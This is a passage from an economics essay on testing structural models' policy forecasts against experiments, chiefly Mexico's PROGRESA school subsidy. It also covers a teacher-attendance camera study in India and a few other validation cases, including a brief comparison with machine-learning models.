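The test was also not blind. Todd had already co-written an analysis of the experiment's effects on enrolment, so those results were available while the model was being developed. A model tuned to them would presumably have predicted boys' enrolment better, but a forecast registered in advance would have been more convincing. The 2023 review gives an early example of advance forecasting from the 1970s, when McFadden and colleagues predicted demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it opened and later checked the prediction against actual use.

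### From one tested subsidy to many untested ones

Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare policies that the experiment had not tested. They calculated that the original subsidy, if available from the start of a marriage, would raise completed schooling from 6.3 to 6.8 years for girls and from 6.4 to 7.0 for boys. Paying every family 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would achieve about a fifth of that gain at nine times the cost.

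The most practical suggestion was to stop paying for grades three to five, which nearly all children attend anyway, and pay about 43% more for grades six to nine. At roughly the same cost, the share of girls finishing ninth grade would rise from 25.8% to 29.3%, and the share of boys from 28.0% to 31.8%. Slightly fewer children would finish sixth grade, because the early payments also help families keep older siblings in school.

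The experiment supports these calculations only in part, because it tested a single schedule of payments. The suggestion also depends on how children respond after primary school, and the model's forecasts were worst for some of those children. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) give the suggestion more support in *Education Choices in Mexico*. Working independently, they fitted a different model and also concluded that moving the money to secondary school would raise enrolment there substantially and do little harm in primary school.

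### What the control villages cannot reveal

Attanasio and colleagues fitted their model to both treatment and control villages, which leaves no group for a clean test. The model covers boys aged 10 to 16, who each choose between school and work, with a payoff at 18 that depends on the highest grade passed. Using both groups let the researchers estimate separate weights for the grant and the wage instead of assuming the weights were equal. Nobody in the control villages receives a grant, so an analyst with only those villages can't estimate its weight and has to get it from another source.

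They illustrate why the weights might differ with a family whose other income is Y. If the child goes to school, the family's utility is Y + g, where g is the grant. If the child works, it is θ(Y + w) − α, where α is the unpleasantness of work and θ says how much a peso is worth to the family when the child works. The advantage of school is then

(1 − θ)Y + g − θw + α

If θ is 0.5, a grant of 1,000 pesos raises this advantage by 1,000, while a wage cut of 1,000 raises it by 500. An analyst who treated the grant as a wage cut would forecast half the true response. Attanasio and colleagues found that the grant had a much stronger effect on enrolment than an equivalent cut in children's wages.

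Todd and Wolpin reply in their review that this finding did not strictly require data from the treatment villages, because the model leaves part of the family's budget unspecified. The formula shows this if we compare the family with an unsubsidised one in which the parents earn g more and the child could earn g less. The higher income adds (1 − θ)g to the advantage of school and the lower wage adds θg, for a total of g. Data from a control village with both rich and poor parents can therefore show the effect of the grant, provided that these families differ only in money.

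The dispute also doesn't explain the error in Todd and Wolpin's forecast for boys, which was too high. Wrongly treating the grant as a wage cut would have made the forecast too low.

A harder problem is that families may care where money comes from. PROGRESA paid mothers, while a child's wages may go to the child or to either parent. The 2023 review describes Angelucci and Attanasio's (2013) study of the programme's later expansion to cities. A standard model of household spending predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they became richer, but the share rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suspected that mothers spend extra money differently from fathers. In households headed by single women, where nobody else could have controlled the money, the model's estimates stayed stable after the programme began. The failed forecast was useful because it drew attention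 to the model's assumption that a family acts as one person.

Attanasio and colleagues found that children's wages were also about 6% higher in the villages with the programme, probably because fewer children were looking for work. Todd and Wolpin held wages fixed in their main forecasts. When they assumed a 25% rise instead, the predicted long-run gain in schooling shrank by 15% for girls and 31% for boys, so a 6% rise would probably have reduced it only a little. Wage changes would matter more if the programme covered a whole labour market for many years.

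### Teachers in front of a camera

Some motives exist only under the new rules. For instance, a person may feel ashamed of taking welfare payments, but researchers can't measure the strength of that shame using data from a place without welfare. In such cases, Todd and Wolpin's review suggests reversing the test by fitting the model to people in the programme and forecasting the behaviour of people outside it.

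Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) ran such a test with teachers in rural India. A charity chose 60 of 120 schools at random and required their teachers to prove their attendance with a tamper-proof camera. These teachers earned a 5% bonus for each day above 20 in a month and lost 5% for each day below, up to a limit. Teachers at the other schools received a flat salary, with occasional checks.

The researchers fitted a model of daily attendance to data from teachers who received bonuses, then used it to forecast the attendance of teachers who did not. If the camera had made teachers attend for reasons besides pay, the model's estimates of their tastes would have included that effect, and its forecasts for teachers without cameras would have been too high. The forecasts were accurate, so the researchers concluded that the camera had done little beyond making the bonus possible. They then used the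 model to design a pay scheme that they calculated would achieve the same attendance for 22% less money.

The test did not single out one account of the teachers' preferences. Two versions of the model forecast the other group about equally well.

A model that forecasts well in one place may forecast less well in another. According to the review, Lise, Seitz and Smith (2015) studied a Canadian experiment that topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. They calibrated their model to the control group and forecast how quickly people in the programme would move into jobs. The forecast was very accurate in British Columbia but too high in New Brunswick. To match the New Brunswick data, they had to assume that looking for work was harder there.

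### Few fair contests with other models

These tests compare a structural model's predictions with what people did, but usually not with the predictions of a model that doesn't include preferences. A fair comparison would fit both models to the same data, all from before the change, and give both the same description of the new rules.

One of the rare cases came from a firm that made a large change to its pension plan in 1982, giving workers over 55 a bonus for retiring. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted several models to data from before the change and forecast how many workers would leave. Todd and Wolpin report that a structural model of workers who look ahead did better than a probit, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no outcomes. This is evidence in favour of inferring preferences, but it comes from a single firm and a comparison with a simple model.

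Keane and Wolpin (1997) got more mixed results with young men's careers. They fitted models to data on men aged 16 to 26 and forecast their jobs at 27 to 44. The structural model predicted white-collar work better than a non-structural model did, but blue-collar work worse. A version in which the men cared only about the present produced implausible forecasts of jobs and wages. This was a weaker test than the pension one, because the men grew older but no rule changed.

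In machine learning, the closest equivalent is a test in which a simulated ant had two legs disabled. The ant adapted with an inferred reward but not with GAIL. This test was easier than forecasting a family's response to a subsidy, because the ant's designers had written its reward and the ant could train in an exact simulation of its new body.

None of the tests described here evaluated large generative models such as Centaur in this way, since even on new tasks Centaur's input included each participant's earlier choices. A fairer test would give such a model records from the control villages and a written description of the subsidy, then have it predict attendance in the treatment villages. PROGRESA itself would be a poor choice, because a language model's training data may have included the results.

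In their review, Todd and Wolpin describe a simpler alternative, a matching method they published in 2008 that does not require inferring preferences. Suppose the parents in a family earn 12,000 pesos, the child could earn 8,000 and the government offers 2,000 for attending school. The family would have 14,000 pesos with the child in school and 20,000 with the child at work. An unsubsidised family in which the parents earn 14,000 and the child could earn 6,000 faces the same choice. To forecast the effect of the subsidy, the analyst looks up how often children in families like the second one attend school.

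The method works only if the data contain enough such families, and only for policies that can be rewritten as a different income and wage. A welfare benefit that shrinks as a person earns more can't be rewritten this way, so analysing it requires a model of preferences.

### What a good forecast supports

When the matching method works, every utility function that fits the old data and depends only on money and school attendance gives the same forecast. A correct forecast is then evidence that families respond to the money on offer and not to its source, but it doesn't help to choose among those utility functions.

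In the Mexican studies, three models that assumed different reasons for children going to school all gave useful answers about a subsidy. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents consider all their children together and enjoy having educated ones. Attanasio and colleagues treat each boy separately and assume he is working towards a reward at 18. Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015), also described in the review, used a far simpler model in which nobody looks ahead and parents decide about each child separately. They too obtained reliable forecasts, both for Mexico and for a similar programme in Ecuador.

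The two models may make different predictions about other changes. If the government promised a large bonus for finishing ninth grade, families who look ahead would respond years before the payment, while families in the simple model would ignore it until the final year. Correctly forecasting the effect of a yearly subsidy is therefore good evidence that a model can forecast the effect of a slightly larger or smaller one, but weak evidence that it can forecast the effect of a distant bonus.

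Rawat and Rust compare simulating a policy to a crash test. The comparison fits behaviour, because an experiment can show whether the simulation predicted it correctly, but the Mexican experiment did not measure anyone's welfare.

Some welfare claims require few assumptions. Among girls aged 12 to 15, 66.5% attended school without the subsidy and 74.4% with it. A family whose daughter would have attended anyway gains the full payment. A family that sends her only because of the subsidy gains between nothing and the full payment, since it could have kept her out of school. The average gain per girl is therefore between 66.5% and 74.4% of the subsidy, whichever utility function is correct. The calculation covers one year's decision, leaves out the small change in wages, and assumes that parents know their own interests.

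It also counts only the parents' gain. Most people would judge a school subsidy by what it does for the children, and a 13-year-old may have wanted something different from what the parents chose. Todd and Wolpin's model includes the parents' enjoyment of their children's schooling but not the children's own lives after they turn 16. Attanasio and colleagues include a benefit in adulthood, but they estimate it from the decision to attend school, so if families underestimate what school is worth, the estimate will be too low. To find out what the extra schooling was worth to the children, someone would have to follow them into adulthood, record what they earned and how they lived, and ask whether they were glad to have stayed in school.
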